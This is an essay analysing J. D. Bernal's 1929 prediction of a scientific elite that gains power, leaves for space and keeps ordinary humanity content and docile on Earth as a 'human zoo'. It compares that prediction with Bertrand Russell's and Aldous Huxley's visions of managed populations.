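# Bernal's human zoo and the idea of a comfortable but irrelevant humanity

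## Bernal's 1929 essay and its two kinds of human being

The human zoo is an image of the far future from the last chapter of J. D. Bernal's *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), a short book of scientific prediction. Bernal, an Irish crystallographer, supposed that humanity might one day divide. A minority, mostly scientists and technicians, would rebuild their bodies as machines and settle in space. Everyone else, whom Bernal called "the old mankind", would stay on Earth much as people are now, well fed and free to enjoy themselves. Those who left might observe them without their ever finding out. Bernal wrote far more about the people who leave, and readers remember the book mostly for them. Philip Ball, for example, places it in the heritage of transhumanism, the movement to use technology to take human beings well past their present limits, in Literary Hub's *Early Visions of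 Transhumanism Were… Wild* (2019).

### The author and the book

Bernal grew up in a Catholic farming family near Nenagh, in County Tipperary, and went to boarding schools in England. His friend C. P. Snow writes in the encyclopedia entry *Bernal, John Desmond* that Bernal was a fervent Catholic who gave up his religion at Cambridge because he could not reconcile it with Marxism. As an undergraduate, Bernal spent most of his time deriving the 230 space groups, the complete list of symmetries that a repeating pattern can have in three dimensions. That work won him a research post under W. H. Bragg at the Royal Institution in London, where he worked out the structure of graphite from how its crystals scatter X-rays. He joined the Communist Party in 1923 and returned to Cambridge in 1927 as a lecturer in structural crystallography, according to Logos' *Review of Andrew Brown, J. D. Bernal*.

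Bernal was 27 at the start of 1929, a specialist with a growing reputation but no book to his name. That February, according to McCray's *Worldly Devils*, the *Daily Herald* announced his predictions to London under the headline "NO MORE SEX!" He turned 28 in May. Kegan Paul published the book in its To-day and To-morrow series, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Bernal, J D*. Bernal was answering two earlier essays by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, *Daedalus* and *The Last Judgment*. His title lists the traditional Christian enemies of the soul, which is partly a lapsed Catholic's joke, but it also names the book's three subjects. The world is physical nature, the flesh is the human body, and the devil is our own psychology.

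### Three struggles, one at a time

Bernal begins by distinguishing two futures that people habitually confuse. "The future of desire" is the one they hope for, and "the future of fate" is the one that will happen regardless. A scientist can study the second only by putting wishes aside. People also take their own society for granted, and mistake accidents of when and where they were born for permanent facts. Bernal thinks wishes distort our view of the near future, where we still care about the people and events involved. We care less about the remote future, and there the trouble is a failure of imagination, so that even good prophets stop at some utopia in which nothing further changes.

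Bernal's positive rule, which comes from the geologist Charles Lyell, is that the present state of things and the forces now at work in it already contain the future. But there are many forces, and they act on one another. Bernal thought he could say fairly well where a single field was heading, but not how fast. Since each field affects the others, uncertainty about the rates grows the further ahead one looks. He therefore follows one line of development while pretending that everything else about humanity stands still, does the same for the next line, and then combines the results. As a check, the lines have to fit together at any given date. For example, nobody will control life chemically without very good chemical apparatus. He leaves out discoveries that nobody has yet imagined, while admitting that one of them could well change the whole course of development.

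The three lines are struggles that he thinks have always occupied mankind. People contend with the forces of nature, with living things (including their own bodies), and with their own desires, fears and stupidities.

Bernal is most confident about the first struggle. He expects materials built to a molecular design, synthetic food, enough of everything for everybody, then rockets, then permanent colonies in space. A typical colony is a hollow globe about ten miles across, made mostly out of asteroid, with perhaps twenty or thirty thousand people floating about inside. He raises the objection that life there would be extremely dull, and concedes that it would be for people as they are now. But he answers that the colonists will have changed, and so already begins to drop the pretence that people stay the same. Those who care most for wild nature can have the Earth, which will no longer need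 to grow everyone's food and can run half wild again. This is the book's first hint that the planet might end up as the home of one particular sort of person.

### Mechanized man

The chapter on the flesh produced the headlines. Bernal started from the idea that the body was wasteful for anyone who lived mainly by thinking, because the limbs were "mere parasites" that used up nine-tenths of the energy in food. Haldane favoured breeding or altering heredity, but Bernal thought this slow and ultimately limited by what flesh and blood can do, and he preferred surgery. He argued that people had been adding foreign objects to themselves since the first clothes and spectacles, and that the decisive step would be to put such objects inside living tissue.

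Bernal imagines the first patient as an eminent physiologist with very little to lose. He has broken his neck or his body has worn out, and he must choose between giving up his body and giving up his life. Experimenters had already kept a dog's brain alive on a supply of blood, and Bernal thought this was three-quarters of the way to doing the same with a man. A brain with no connection to the outside world would be as good as dead, so the surgeons connect its nerves to electrical apparatus that can carry messages in and out. Bernal allows that this story may be far-fetched and offers a slower route, in which people retrain superfluous nerves to detect radio waves, infra-red light or X-rays. Either way, if the early patients found the result tolerable, the operation might become the regular end to an ordinary life.

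A person who goes through with it would begin life outside the womb, in one of the embryo factories that Haldane had predicted. The next sixty to a hundred and twenty years, which Bernal calls "larval", sound pleasant, with dancing, poetry, love-making, perhaps some reproduction, and no guilt about wasting time. The person would then enter a stage like a chrysalis, in which surgeons convert the old organs and graft on new ones. A period of re-education would follow, in which the patient learns to interpret the new senses and work the new limbs before emerging as mechanized man.

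Bernal's mechanized man has his brain inside a short, rigid cylinder, probably made of some new fibrous material, in fluid kept at an even temperature. An artificial heart, lungs and digestive system outside the cylinder supply it with fresh blood. The eyes stay attached and look into an optical box that can switch between periscopes, telescopes, microscopes and television. His appendages are modelled on a crustacean's and range from tiny manipulators to heavy levers, and some of his organs repair the others. Much of his other equipment is not attached to him. He sees, touches and handles distant things through remote instruments that others can use after him. With little reason to travel, he might hardly move. His brain could last three hundred years, perhaps a thousand. This is only the scientific model. Bernal expected many other forms, and declined to guess what shapes people might choose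 for their beauty.

Bernal anticipated the obvious objection that none of this is necessary, since an unaltered person could simply operate better and better machines. He grants that the first transformed men might perform worse than healthy ones, but points out that they would still be better off than dead, and this does seem enough to get the practice started. He then says that human physiology must sooner or later limit progress, after which mechanized man pulls ahead. He gives no real argument for this. If outside instruments kept pace, the cylinder would be a treatment for the dying, and it is hard to see why it would produce two lasting types of human being.

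### Compound minds

Bernal reasons that once surgeons can join a nerve to an electrical device, they can join it to a cell in another person's brain, by wire or radio. At first people would use the link to think together more efficiently. Over time some links would become permanent, until several brains worked as one organism, which he calls a compound mind. Each member would keep some individuality, because connections within a brain would remain denser than those between brains.

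A single mechanized man still dies eventually, but a compound mind can go on for ever, barring accidents, because it takes in new members as old ones fail and dying members pass their memories and feelings into the common stock beforehand. Its members would also be less isolated than people are now, because they would share feelings directly instead of only describing them to one another. Bernal expected a division of labour to follow, with some brains looking after the rest and some specializing in perception, and with members of unequal rank. He also expected a different sense of time, in which geological change would look like movement. He could not say whether the compound minds would go on merging until only one was left, or multiply and come into conflict, but he leaned towards many because of the distances in space.

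The last step replaces the brain itself. Bernal supposes that people will learn to manufacture living material and use it as freely as they now use metals. In his account, this material gradually takes over the lower functions of the brain, such as reflexes and memory. The brain spreads out into separate groups of cells, and synthetic parts replace organic ones. He asserts without argument that consciousness would continue unbroken through each replacement. In the end none of the original flesh is left, except perhaps as a relic.

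These successors begin as people. A mechanized man has already lived an ordinary human life for decades, and a compound mind grows out of members who lived such lives. Bernal wrote before the electronic computer existed (his 1968 foreword lists it among later inventions), and machines never take over the thinking in his scheme. He does imagine artificial life, but he expects people to keep it as an aid to their own activity and to let it evolve freely only in experiments.

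Beings who start out human may not stay sympathetic to humans, though, and Bernal's method of following separate lines of change is of limited help in predicting whether they will. When he combines the lines, the physical and bodily changes fit together, because a being that needs little oxygen and no ordinary food is well suited to space. But rebuilding the body is bound to alter the mind in ways no one can foresee, and he expects people to operate first and discover the consequences afterwards. They might gain enormously in mental grasp, or they might wreck themselves. He concludes that the psychology of a fully mechanized being "must remain a mystery".

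### Humanizers and mechanizers

In the chapter on the flesh, Bernal puts off the question of whether everybody would go through this. He approaches it in the next chapter by asking what could stop the whole programme. His answer is the devil, by which he means ourselves. People might lose the desire for progress, or they might keep it but find mechanization hateful. Bernal expects even the milder changes to repel most people, and admits that he felt the distaste himself while imagining them.

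Bernal treats the outcome as a race. Faster change provokes a more violent reaction, but each change also gives more power to the group bringing it about. The mechanists had always won so far, but a serious breakdown of industrial civilization could let their opponents win, and he thought this might be closer than people supposed. He doesn't pick a winner, and says each side must follow its own desires and accept that the other may be equally right.

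In the chapter's final paragraph, he adds a possibility he calls the most unexpected, though not necessarily the least likely. Neither side wins, and the human race splits. The humanizers get the full human life on Earth that they want, while the mechanizers leave them to it and go beyond it. Bernal calls this dimorphism, the biological term for a species having two distinct forms. One section develops "a fully-balanced humanity" while the other is "groping unsteadily beyond it". This description is kinder to the humanizers than one might expect from someone who imagined human brains living in cylinders. It is also hard to reconcile with his account of mechanized man. If ordinary life is the larval stage, then the humanizers live out that stage and stop. Bernal's vocabulary therefore supports two opposite views of them, as complete human beings and as creatures that never grew up.

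Bernal expressly offers the bodily details as "a fable", since surgery and biochemistry were too young for anything firmer. He is much bolder about the general scheme, writing that it, "or something like it", has "about an even chance" of coming true. No calculation lies behind the figure, and "something like it" could cover many outcomes. The estimate also covers the transformation of humanity as a whole. The zoo needs several further things to happen, including a lasting split and successors who let the others live, so on a strict reading its chance should be well below even. But a few lines after introducing the zoo, Bernal calls it a "possible and probable" solution, so he may not have been estimating so strictly. In the 1968 foreword, he still thought the book had "validity in its own right". He judged the section on the devil the most important, if too Freudian, and thought the closing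 chapters, where the zoo appears, most in need of revision.

The passage is only two sentences long. By that point Bernal has imagined scientists running the world and drawing apart from everyone else, and he has just considered whether the Earth has room for both kinds. Space offers a solution, because the mechanizers can take the heavens and leave the Earth to old mankind, whom they regard with "a curious reverence". He adds that the Earth might become a human zoo, "so intelligently managed that its inhabitants are not aware" that they live there for observation and experiment.

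## How a scientific minority takes control and separates

Most of the last chapter deals with how the split could come about. Bernal means to justify his belief in the scheme by looking at causes already at work, rather than by piling up hypotheses about the future. He doesn't always keep to this fairly strict standard. Some steps in his argument rely on causes that a reader in 1929 could have observed, but others rely on comparisons with plants, fish and insects.

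### Life after hunger

Bernal begins by asking what the human race is for, meaning what its societies actually do. He sets aside "For the glory of God" because, however true, it applies equally to the rest of creation. He answers that human societies exist to produce food or, if one counts comfort, to satisfy bodies, whereas insect societies exist to raise a brood. He writes that hunger and sex still dominate the animal side of human life, but he thinks humanity is within sight of satisfying both, since capitalist firms and Soviet planners are already working methodically on the supply of necessities. In his view, permanent plenty now requires only permanent peace. He allows that stupidity and competing interests might delay it for centuries, but he is sure it will come.

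Once everyone has enough, a society organized around getting enough has no obvious purpose left. People might settle down, like the social insects, to "an eternity of methodical enjoyment", or they might find a new aim, which Bernal suggests could be thought itself. Primates developed intelligence to get what they wanted from a difficult world, and he suggests that such a means can become an end. In his analogy, some plants took up eating and became animals that live to eat, and people might likewise come to "live to think instead of thinking to live". The analogy is poor biology, since animals do not descend from plants, and it gives no reason why plenty should produce thinkers rather than contented eaters. Bernal more or less concedes the second point when he calls a humanity that stays stable for millennia "not impossible", but he leaves that case out to consider only futures in which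 something develops, and the rest of his argument depends on that choice.

### Fish and aristocracies

Bernal also expects a split because evolution rarely transforms a whole population. He observes that "more fish remain in the sea than ever came out of it". More often, one successful variation spreads beside the older forms or at their expense, so if people become something new, probably only some of them will. Bernal would have found this argument overwhelming if man were an ordinary species. But humanity had become virtually a single society for the first time, and he knew of no precedent for a new type arising within one. He therefore suggests that a society could produce another society rather than a new kind of solitary creature. The new society would at first be only a part of the old one and then grow more and more distinct from it.

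The analogy makes a partial change look normal but doesn't explain what would cause one. Bernal himself also exposes a weakness in it later in the chapter. Scientists need everyone else to build things for them and to provide a steady supply of gifted children, while the animals that moved onto land needed neither from the fish.

Bernal looks to history for what could cause a lasting separation. He argues that no ruling class or dominant culture has stayed permanently above other people, though many seemed to, because they differed from the majority only superficially and were not advancing in a way that kept widening the gap. Either they fell or their advantages spread to everyone. He thought this was happening to western culture in his own time, since eastern countries were rapidly copying it just when its dominance was clearest. An elite of taste or good living would not stay separate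 either, because it would only reach a fuller version of ordinary human life before everyone else did.

Scientists might be the exception. In earlier centuries they had worked alone or in small groups, but industry had increased their numbers and drawn them closer together. Their advantage can also grow, because a group that keeps making discoveries has moved on by the time others learn what it used to know. This is a reasonable causal claim, but it requires scientists to discover things faster than others learn them. That isn't obviously true of scientists with ordinary bodies, who publish their results and whose children have to learn everything from the beginning. Bernal seems to see the difficulty. He says that even a scientific state could maintain itself only by perpetually increasing its power over its living and non-living surroundings. If it stopped, it would relapse into pedantry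 and become "a perfectly ordinary aristocracy".

### From advice to sovereignty

Bernal thought that scientific experts might run more and more of the world, and that America, China and Russia had consciously begun to adapt to the idea. He expects that scientific bodies will start out as advisers and probably never become anything else. But with every advance towards a more rational psychology, advice gains power at the expense of force. Meanwhile, people's idea of their private interest broadens to include some consideration for humanity. Together these changes shift real sovereignty to the advisory bodies without altering their formal position. The scientists then keep the world going as "an efficient food and comfort machine" and work out the secrets of nature for themselves. Everyone else may be quite content to leave the machine to people who run it better, the step that most resembles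 recent arguments about AI.

Bernal does not explain the crucial point, which is why a government would have to take advice it disliked. He returned to the idea nine years later in *The Social Function of Science*, where he writes that in scientific work "Not orders, but advice, determine action", because honest advice conveys facts that nobody can wish away (Bernal, 1938). This is a fair description of colleagues in a laboratory, who can repeat one another's experiments, but a minister cannot check the advice that way and has to take it on trust.

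In *Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924), the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave a less flattering account of how people who are supposed to serve an organization come to control it. A railway company's shareholders have no adequate way to organize against its directors, so in practice the directors do as they like. Even officials who depend on persuasion may control the relevant publicity so completely that they can always rely on a majority. None of this requires anyone to become more rational, but it would work equally well for directors who knew no science, and Bernal's account requires power to go to scientists in particular.

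Bernal names Russell as someone appalled by the prospect of rulers who use psychology and physiology to keep the masses docile. He doesn't name a book, but he remarks that the dreams of Daedalus and the doom of Icarus may both come true, which points to Haldane's essay and Russell's reply to it. Bernal accepts that such methods will exist but insists that only scientists could rule by them for long. If the existing rulers tried, they would gradually become less efficient while the intelligent people they had excluded became better at opposing them, leading to a revolution.

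Russell also expected rulers to slacken, but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He imagined a world government founded by force, in which the losers give up hope after the first half-dozen revolts fail. The winners then feel secure and become less energetic and less tyrannical. He also doubted that scientists would stay in charge of anything they began. Scientists imagine people like themselves administering their reforms, he argued, but average officials take over once a reform is achieved, and better techniques do not make those officials' aims more sensible.

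Russell seems to have the stronger argument here. Bernal assumes that the techniques for making people docile work only when scientists control them. Incompetent rulers might well bungle them, but they could also hire competent people. Bernal comes close to saying this in his chapter on the devil, where he remarks that the ruling class pays the piper and calls the tune, and that genius is potent only when it fits the tendencies of its age. He answers that science, which industry has raised to power, may in turn become the tradition that directs everything else. This is possible, but he gives no argument that it will happen.

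### The ten per cent

Bernal uses the surgery and space colonies of his earlier chapters to explain how the scientists who run the world would become a separate kind of being. Once the process had started, particularly on the bodily side, there would be "an effective bar" between altered and unaltered people. Outsiders can't get a new body by imitation, as they could a habit or a theory. But they could have the operation if the surgeons offered it, so the bar is permanent only if most people refuse to cross it or the scientists stop them. Bernal mostly seems to be counting on refusal.

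The people who separate are the scientists "and those who thought like them", a class of technicians and experts that Bernal puts at perhaps ten per cent or so of the world's population. He doesn't explain this estimate. The world had about two billion people in 1929, so ten per cent would have been around two hundred million, far more than the number of people doing research. In Britain, the trade union for scientific workers mostly had fewer than a thousand members, according to *Red Scientist* (Rose and Rose, 2017). The figure makes more sense as a guess at how many people it takes to run an advanced industrial society. Bernal gives practical reasons for letting this group separate instead of trying to bring everybody along. Trying to change the whole population would mean a bitter struggle, and leaving most people as they were would avoid it and reduce their hostility.

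Bernal thinks that, given peace, plenty and freedom, most people might be content to ignore the "fanatical but useful people" who distort their bodies or blow themselves into space. They might later realize from the sheer size of the changes that something important and terrifying had happened, but by then they could do nothing about it. Even if hatred of science then wiped it out on Earth, people would already have carried it into space.

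In the previous chapter, Bernal describes how people reach this point without choosing it. He expects sane objectors at every stage to urge humanity to remain in its "natural" state, by which they usually mean the last stage but one in their own cultural history. But the secondary consequences of what everyone has already done will carry the objectors along with the rest.

Bernal's account of how a warning can come too late is persuasive, but only if the scientists have already left Earth. While they are still there, building rockets with other people's labour, a frightened majority could stop them. The scientists also hold sovereignty because they run the system that supplies food and comfort, but they become safe from interference by moving away from it. Bernal never explains who runs it afterwards, unless it is the managers of the zoo.

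### What holds the scientists back

After describing how science might move into space, Bernal admits that he has neglected weighty considerations against such a separation. Scientists have never been a hereditary or even a closed caste, and they depend on everyone else for labour and recruits. Experiments were becoming more complex, and laboratories increasingly resembled factories, with growing numbers of purely routine workers. The projects he had in mind would require many times more of them. Demand for first-class minds was also growing, especially in theoretical work, and the only sure way to find them was to educate everybody. That would remain true until someone could identify a future genius as an infant or an ovum, or turn any infant into a genius through suitable schooling.

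Bernal's chapter on the devil makes both needs look larger. He compares the scientist of his day to a primitive hunter, who tracks his prey alone or in a small party and owes much of his success to the richness of nature and the small number of competitors. He expected those conditions to end. Research would then have to become more like farming, with hundreds of workers following a plan for many years, and the routine parts would go to people who would not have been scientific workers in his day. He also worries that the problems may grow faster than the number of people able to make progress on them, however good the schools are. He guesses that this won't happen, because nature has never yet been as complicated as it looks.

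The other obstacle is that scientists feel they belong with the rest of humanity, and recruiting them from wider and wider circles reinforces this feeling. Bernal considered it probably the strongest factor, and wrote that dimorphism would be impossible as long as individual scientists had it. In his view, scientists plainly resembled other people in everything except their work, and would be more shocked than anyone to hear that they were creating a new species and abandoning the bulk of mankind. They felt they were serving humanity whether they were inventing submarines or depth charges.

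Tribune's *When Science Met Socialism* reports that in 1931 most of Britain's scientific establishment hoped to stay out of national politics, and motions for closer cooperation between scientists and the state failed.

Bernal nevertheless expects both obstacles to weaken with time. Scientists still had to beg for money in 1929, but he thinks their technical importance is bound to give them large funds of their own to administer. Scientific corporations might then become almost independent states and undertake their largest experiments without consulting the outside world, which would be less and less able to judge what the experiments were about. Scientists in this position would tend to identify with the progress of science rather than with a class, a nation or humanity. The rest of the population, educated to put scientific values above moral and political ones, would be much less likely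 to oppose them effectively. Nobody needs to plan the separation, because scientists do not control where science leads, and their work may push them into it without their noticing or wanting it. Bernal writes that "their curiosity and its effects may be stronger than their humanity." The balance was against a split in 1929, but it could turn "almost imperceptibly".

This is a plausible account of how loyalties would change, since people who work apart from others and answer only to one another may well stop thinking of outsiders as their own kind. Such a separation would do much less to reduce the need for labour, because even a corporation with plenty of money has workers who can strike. Bernal says the scientists would stop depending on outsiders for recruits if they could spot genius in the ovum or produce it at will, but he gives no reason to expect either. He adds only that the whole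 question would become one of numbers once an authority controlled the quantity and quality of the population.

He also overlooks that recruiting might make the split easier. By his own account, unscientific governments fall because they exclude intelligent people, who then organize against them. A scientific class that took in every able child would leave the majority with hardly any intelligent people to organize against it.

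### Which kind of state would allow it

Bernal doubted that an ordinary capitalist state would let a scientific corporation grow so wealthy and powerful. He thought the world would very probably have to pass first through a complete dictatorship of the proletariat, the Marxist term for a state in which the working class holds power. He had in mind a Soviet state that, unlike the Soviet Union of the time, no longer had to fear capitalist attack. In such a state the scientific institutions would gradually become the government, which would be "a further stage of the Marxian hierarchy of domination". Predicting a new ruling class after the workers' victory was odd for a Communist, because Marx expected that victory to end the rule of one class over another.

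Bernal had been a party member for years by then, but Rose and Rose say he wrote the book "before and while he was becoming a Marxist". They trace his confidence in exceptional intellectuals to an English socialist tradition that included Bernard Shaw, H. G. Wells and the Webbs. In *Cosmos-Politanism*, a history of transhumanist political thought, Bell and Taillandier find a similar confidence among socialist and liberal transhumanists of every period. They call it vanguardism, the belief that a scientific or economic elite has a vital role in identifying and pursuing humanity's priorities. In their account, Haldane and Bernal took the Soviet Union as a model of scientific social organization and saw a technocratic world government as the ideal way to bring morality and politics into line with technology.

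Bell and Taillandier write that Bernal's aristocracy of scientific intelligence would lead humanity into the new age. This fits the pages in which experts acquire sovereignty, and Haldane's hope in *Daedalus* that selective breeding and embryo factories would raise the intelligence of the whole population. It fits the rest of Bernal's chapter less well. A vanguard normally goes ahead so that others can follow, but Bernal distinguished his scientists from earlier elites precisely because the rest of humanity would not follow them.

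Bernal's prediction about capitalism proved wrong. British science between the wars was indeed poorly funded. Rose and Rose give the pay of a researcher or lecturer as £150 to £450 a year. In 1936 Bernal made the first detailed estimates of British spending on science and arrived at no more than 0.1 per cent of national product, against 0.6 per cent in the United States. But Sheehan, a Marxist who defends his politics, concedes in *J D Bernal* that he underestimated how far capitalism would come to incorporate science. She writes that science is no longer marginal or short of funds, and that market norms increasingly shape research even when the public pays for it. Science therefore received the money without a workers' state, but did not gain the independence that Bernal expected to come with it.

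Soviet scientists had a similar bargain earlier. According to Tribune, the state released its best researchers from teaching and put them in lavishly funded laboratories, where they had prestige and access to policy makers but worked under much more direct government supervision.

Those who wanted a part in policy itself fared worse. Saint-Andre's *Revolt of the Engineers, Part III* quotes the historian Loren Graham on Peter Palchinsky, a Russian engineer who argued that engineers should propose where industry should develop and in what form, instead of waiting for higher authorities to hand them technical problems. This is close to the change Bernal was predicting. The secret police arrested Palchinsky in 1928, and the state later executed him. In 1930 a show trial convicted a group of engineers and economists of plotting a coup as the "Industrial Party". According to The Christian Science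 Monitor's *Stalin's Collision Course With 20th-Century Technology*, Soviet engineers learned from this to avoid public policy by specializing to an extraordinary degree. On one visit, for example, Graham met a woman whose degree was in ball bearings for paper mills.

Writing during the Cold War, the American engineering society ASME (1955) argued that Soviet scientists and engineers had vital skills, which gave them a power that could challenge the Party's, so the Party deeply suspected them and took strong measures to keep control. Bernal also starts from the state's dependence on its experts, but he expects the state to give way. A ruling party would have this reason to fear its experts even without a foreign enemy. This weakens one reply Bernal could have made, that the Soviet Union never became the secure state he had specified.

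The hardest case for Bernal's theory is Trofim Lysenko, whose false theories of genetics Stalin backed. According to Tribune, this backing led to the persecution of scientists and teachers who objected. Stalin chose the advice he preferred, and those who gave better advice could not make him take it. Bernal knew of the clash between Lysenko and the geneticists, though Sheehan thinks he did not grasp how serious it was. Bernal interceded for Soviet physicists under arrest but never criticized the Soviet Union in public.

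Bernal's view of the scientific minority had changed by the time of his 1938 essay. He still holds that science can in the long run dominate the other forces in society, provided it becomes conscious of its purpose. But he now expects it to stop being "a special discipline of a selected few" and to become the common heritage of mankind. In 1929 he had seen widening recruitment as slowing the split. On this later view, recruitment would keep widening until there was no separate body of scientists left to break away.

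## How the rest of humanity is kept content

Bernal gives his scientists a "dual function" of doing research and running the food and comfort machine. He describes everyone else in half a sentence, as happy and prosperous people who enjoy their bodies, practise the arts and patronize the religions. This is a decent list, close to the pleasures he allows mechanized man in youth, before the surgery. But it leaves out politics, and work appears only as the "harmless occupations" into which the rulers direct people.

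Bernal predicts that discoveries in psychology and physiology will let the ruling powers direct the masses into harmless occupations and maintain "a perfect docility under the appearance of perfect freedom". He doesn't describe any techniques for doing this or explain why they would be needed, even though he has just suggested that people may be quite happy to let others who are more efficient run the machine.

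### Satisfaction, delegation and manipulation

Bernal conflates satisfaction, delegation and manipulation. People are satisfied when they have what they want. They delegate when they knowingly leave decisions to somebody else. Their rulers manipulate them by shaping what they want or believe so that they never think of objecting. Any of these can occur without the others. A well-fed person may still want a vote on how the food supply is run, and a miserable one may leave it to the experts because he can't follow the argument.

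Bernal is unclear about whether rulers will keep people docile. He writes that people "may" be content to leave the machine to others, but that science "will" give rulers the means of keeping them docile. On a strict reading, he predicts only that the means will exist. He then says that "this cannot happen" unless the rulers are scientists, as if he expected docility. But the freedom he later lists alongside peace and plenty seems to be actual freedom.

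Bernal's argument depends on this more at some steps than at others. Real power can pass to advisory bodies under an unchanged constitution only if people delegate it, and he gives their satisfaction as the reason to expect that they will. The scientists can leave for space as long as the majority doesn't stop them, and the majority could let them go while keeping control of its own food supply. Neither step requires manipulation if people are willing.

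But Bernal himself expected even the milder changes to repel most people, and good food and plenty of art would not obviously cure that. So the docility techniques, which look like an extra, are probably what his argument relies on to deal with opponents. The zoo also requires deception, since its inhabitants must not find out what they are there for. (Whether hidden management wrongs people who are content is a separate question, which Bernal doesn't raise.)

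Relying on manipulation creates a problem for Bernal, because once rulers can produce contentment at will, people's contentment is no longer evidence that they agreed to anything.

### The Melanesian existence

Bernal also imagined a contented humanity with no managers. In the chapter on the devil he takes up the Freudian idea that intellectual and artistic work compensates for unsatisfied, more primitive desires. If so, a sounder psychology might let people satisfy those desires directly, and ordinary life would use up the energy that suppression now forces into science and art. The human race might then settle permanently into "an idyllic, Melanesian existence" of eating, drinking, friendliness, love-making, dancing and singing.

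This future includes the whole species. Nobody rebuilds their body or leaves for space, and no scientists remain in charge, because the new psychology treated their curiosity as a symptom and removed it. Bernal presents this future as a rival to his entire programme. He prefers an alternative in which freeing people from inner conflict helps their thinking more than it harms it, and lets them live fully human and fully intellectual lives at the same time. He thinks such people would never be satisfied with endless metaphysics, like the immortals in Bernard Shaw's plays, and would need to transform the universe and themselves.

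This is hard to reconcile with the last chapter. Bernal needs the same sound psychology to make the scientific ten per cent want to transform the universe and to keep the other ninety per cent happy with food and dancing. But a psychology that has either effect on one group ought to have it on the other. He could answer that people differ by temperament, or that the scientists would treat other people differently from themselves, but the second answer means the scientists would again be manipulating everyone else.

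At least one modern account merges the two futures. In *Posthumans' Inhumanity to Man* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2016), a review of Charles Rubin's book against transhumanism, *Eclipse of Man*, Nathaniel Comfort writes that Bernal predicted cyborg rulers who would control the "blissful, ignorant 'Melanesians'" in a world engineered to provide for them. Bernal uses "Melanesians" only for the future without cyborgs. Comfort is summarizing Rubin here, so the merger may not be his own. The two futures are easy to confuse because daily life would be much the same in both, but merging them leaves out Bernal's idea that people might settle into idle happiness without anyone ruling them.

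The phrase is also a colonial stereotype. In 1929 foreign powers governed all of Melanesia, the group of islands from New Guinea to Fiji. Bernal treats its peoples as having no work or ambition, leaving out their farming, seafaring, trade and wars, as well as the plantations where many laboured for Europeans. The stereotype helps his argument by making a happy, unchanging society seem familiar, though he has no evidence that one has ever existed. SF Encyclopedia makes a related comparison, describing the Earth of Bernal's last chapter as a "Reservation" under benevolent supervision, though Bernal mentions only reverence, observation and experiment.

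### Russell's docile workers

Russell had already suggested some of the techniques that Bernal did not specify. In *Icarus*, he considered controlling people's emotions through the ductless glands, which release hormones into the blood. In a society ruled by a few, the state could use injections to give rulers' children the disposition to command and workers' children the disposition to obey, and even the best socialist orator would be powerless against them. His argument required only that physiology find some way of controlling emotion, which he thought scarcely possible to doubt. He also noted that American advertisers already employed eminent psychologists to teach them how to produce irrational belief, and that such men might one day be useful for persuading voters that their governments were wise and good.

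All these methods serve the people who use them. Russell's general fear was that science would increase the power of dominant groups instead of making people happy. Bernal's rulers, by contrast, want docility mostly so that they can get on with their research.

Two years after Bernal's book, Russell gave a much fuller picture in *The Scientific Outlook* (1931). He had moved closer to Bernal's view of who would rule. In *Icarus*, average officials take over whatever scientists begin, but in the later book the nominal rulers grow lazy and, like the Merovingian kings of early medieval France, let their servants usurp their powers. The experts gradually become the real government of the world, though they may conceal this by leaving the forms of democracy intact.

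Russell also explains better than Bernal why people would leave things to experts. William Jennings Bryan made currency an issue in the American presidential election of 1896, but in Russell's view the people who voted for him would have done so anyway. If the central banks mismanage credit and cause enormous misery, very few people will know. On this account, control can pass to experts even if voters are neither comfortable nor willing, because voters lack the knowledge to exercise it themselves.

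Once in power, the experts set out to make ordinary people "docile, industrious, punctual, thoughtless, and contented", and they probably care most about contentment. To do this they use psychoanalysis, biochemistry and behaviourism, the school of psychology that explains conduct by conditioning. Biochemists choose the children's diet. The children spend much of their time outdoors, get no more book-learning than they need, and learn to be "co-operative", meaning that they do exactly what everybody else is doing. As adults they work short hours with no fear of destitution, and the governing class keeps inventing new amusements for them. Separate breeding and schooling eventually make the two classes almost different species. Russell also predicts, without comment, that Black workers would do certain kinds of inferior work.

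Russell grants that the workers may be fairly happy, and most of his gloom concerns other people, such as the rare worker's child who turns out late to be as clever as the rulers. The rulers may promote him if he abandons his old associates, but if he stays loyal, they reluctantly send him to "the lethal chamber" before he can spread revolt. Bernal also relied on his scientific class to absorb clever outsiders, but he never asked what it would do with those who refused to join.

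The rulers have to give up family affection and close friendship for the sake of the state, and censors listen to their conversations through microphones. Russell expects this life to make them cruel, and expects them to show that cruelty in experiments on human beings. In his account, the system ends in bloodshed or "the rediscovery of joy". He wonders whether even this is too hopeful, since the rulers might find drugs that make people put up with anything.

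This bears directly on Bernal's reply to *Icarus*, because Russell now makes the rulers scientists and their rule still goes wrong. Elderly heads of department dislike discoveries that upset the fundamentals of their subject, so their juniors learn to hide such ideas and progress slows. By Bernal's own test, the scientific rulers would then be just an ordinary aristocracy. Neither man had much evidence, and Russell's step from suppressed affection to sadism is as speculative as anything in Bernal. But Russell considers how ruling would affect the rulers, which Bernal barely does.

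The Spectator's *Science and Knowledge* (1931) found Russell's society improbable, at least in the short run, because no existing education or eugenic science could produce such an elite, and because Marxist theory and communist practice both firmly opposed such class divisions. The second objection also applies to Bernal's scientific rulers. Russell had already answered it in his book. He thought a socialist state would be just as oligarchic as a capitalist one, and perhaps more so, because the same people would hold economic and political power and control propaganda.

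### Huxley's Brave New World

Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) is the best-known depiction of a population kept content by its rulers. Its World Controllers condition children to be obedient and keep adults happy with a drug called soma. According to the Royal Literary Fund, the Controllers are not obviously evil and feel no need to be, since people gladly do what the Controllers want. On that reading, Huxley's target was the consumer capitalism of his day, which needs loyal customers who believe they are choosing freely. Those customers would also be docile under an appearance of freedom, but sellers would produce that docility for profit, without any scientist planning it.

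Huxley's society resembles the Melanesian existence at least as much as it resembles Bernal's last chapter. Conditioning makes every caste like its place, including the highest, and the Controllers suppress new science because it might upset the arrangement, so no group is advancing beyond the rest. Misfits go to remote islands, whereas Bernal's leave for space and continue human development there. The main objector in the novel is John, "the Savage", who claims the right to be unhappy. Huxley needed someone who grew up outside the system to make this claim, since a conditioned citizen would probably not have thought to.

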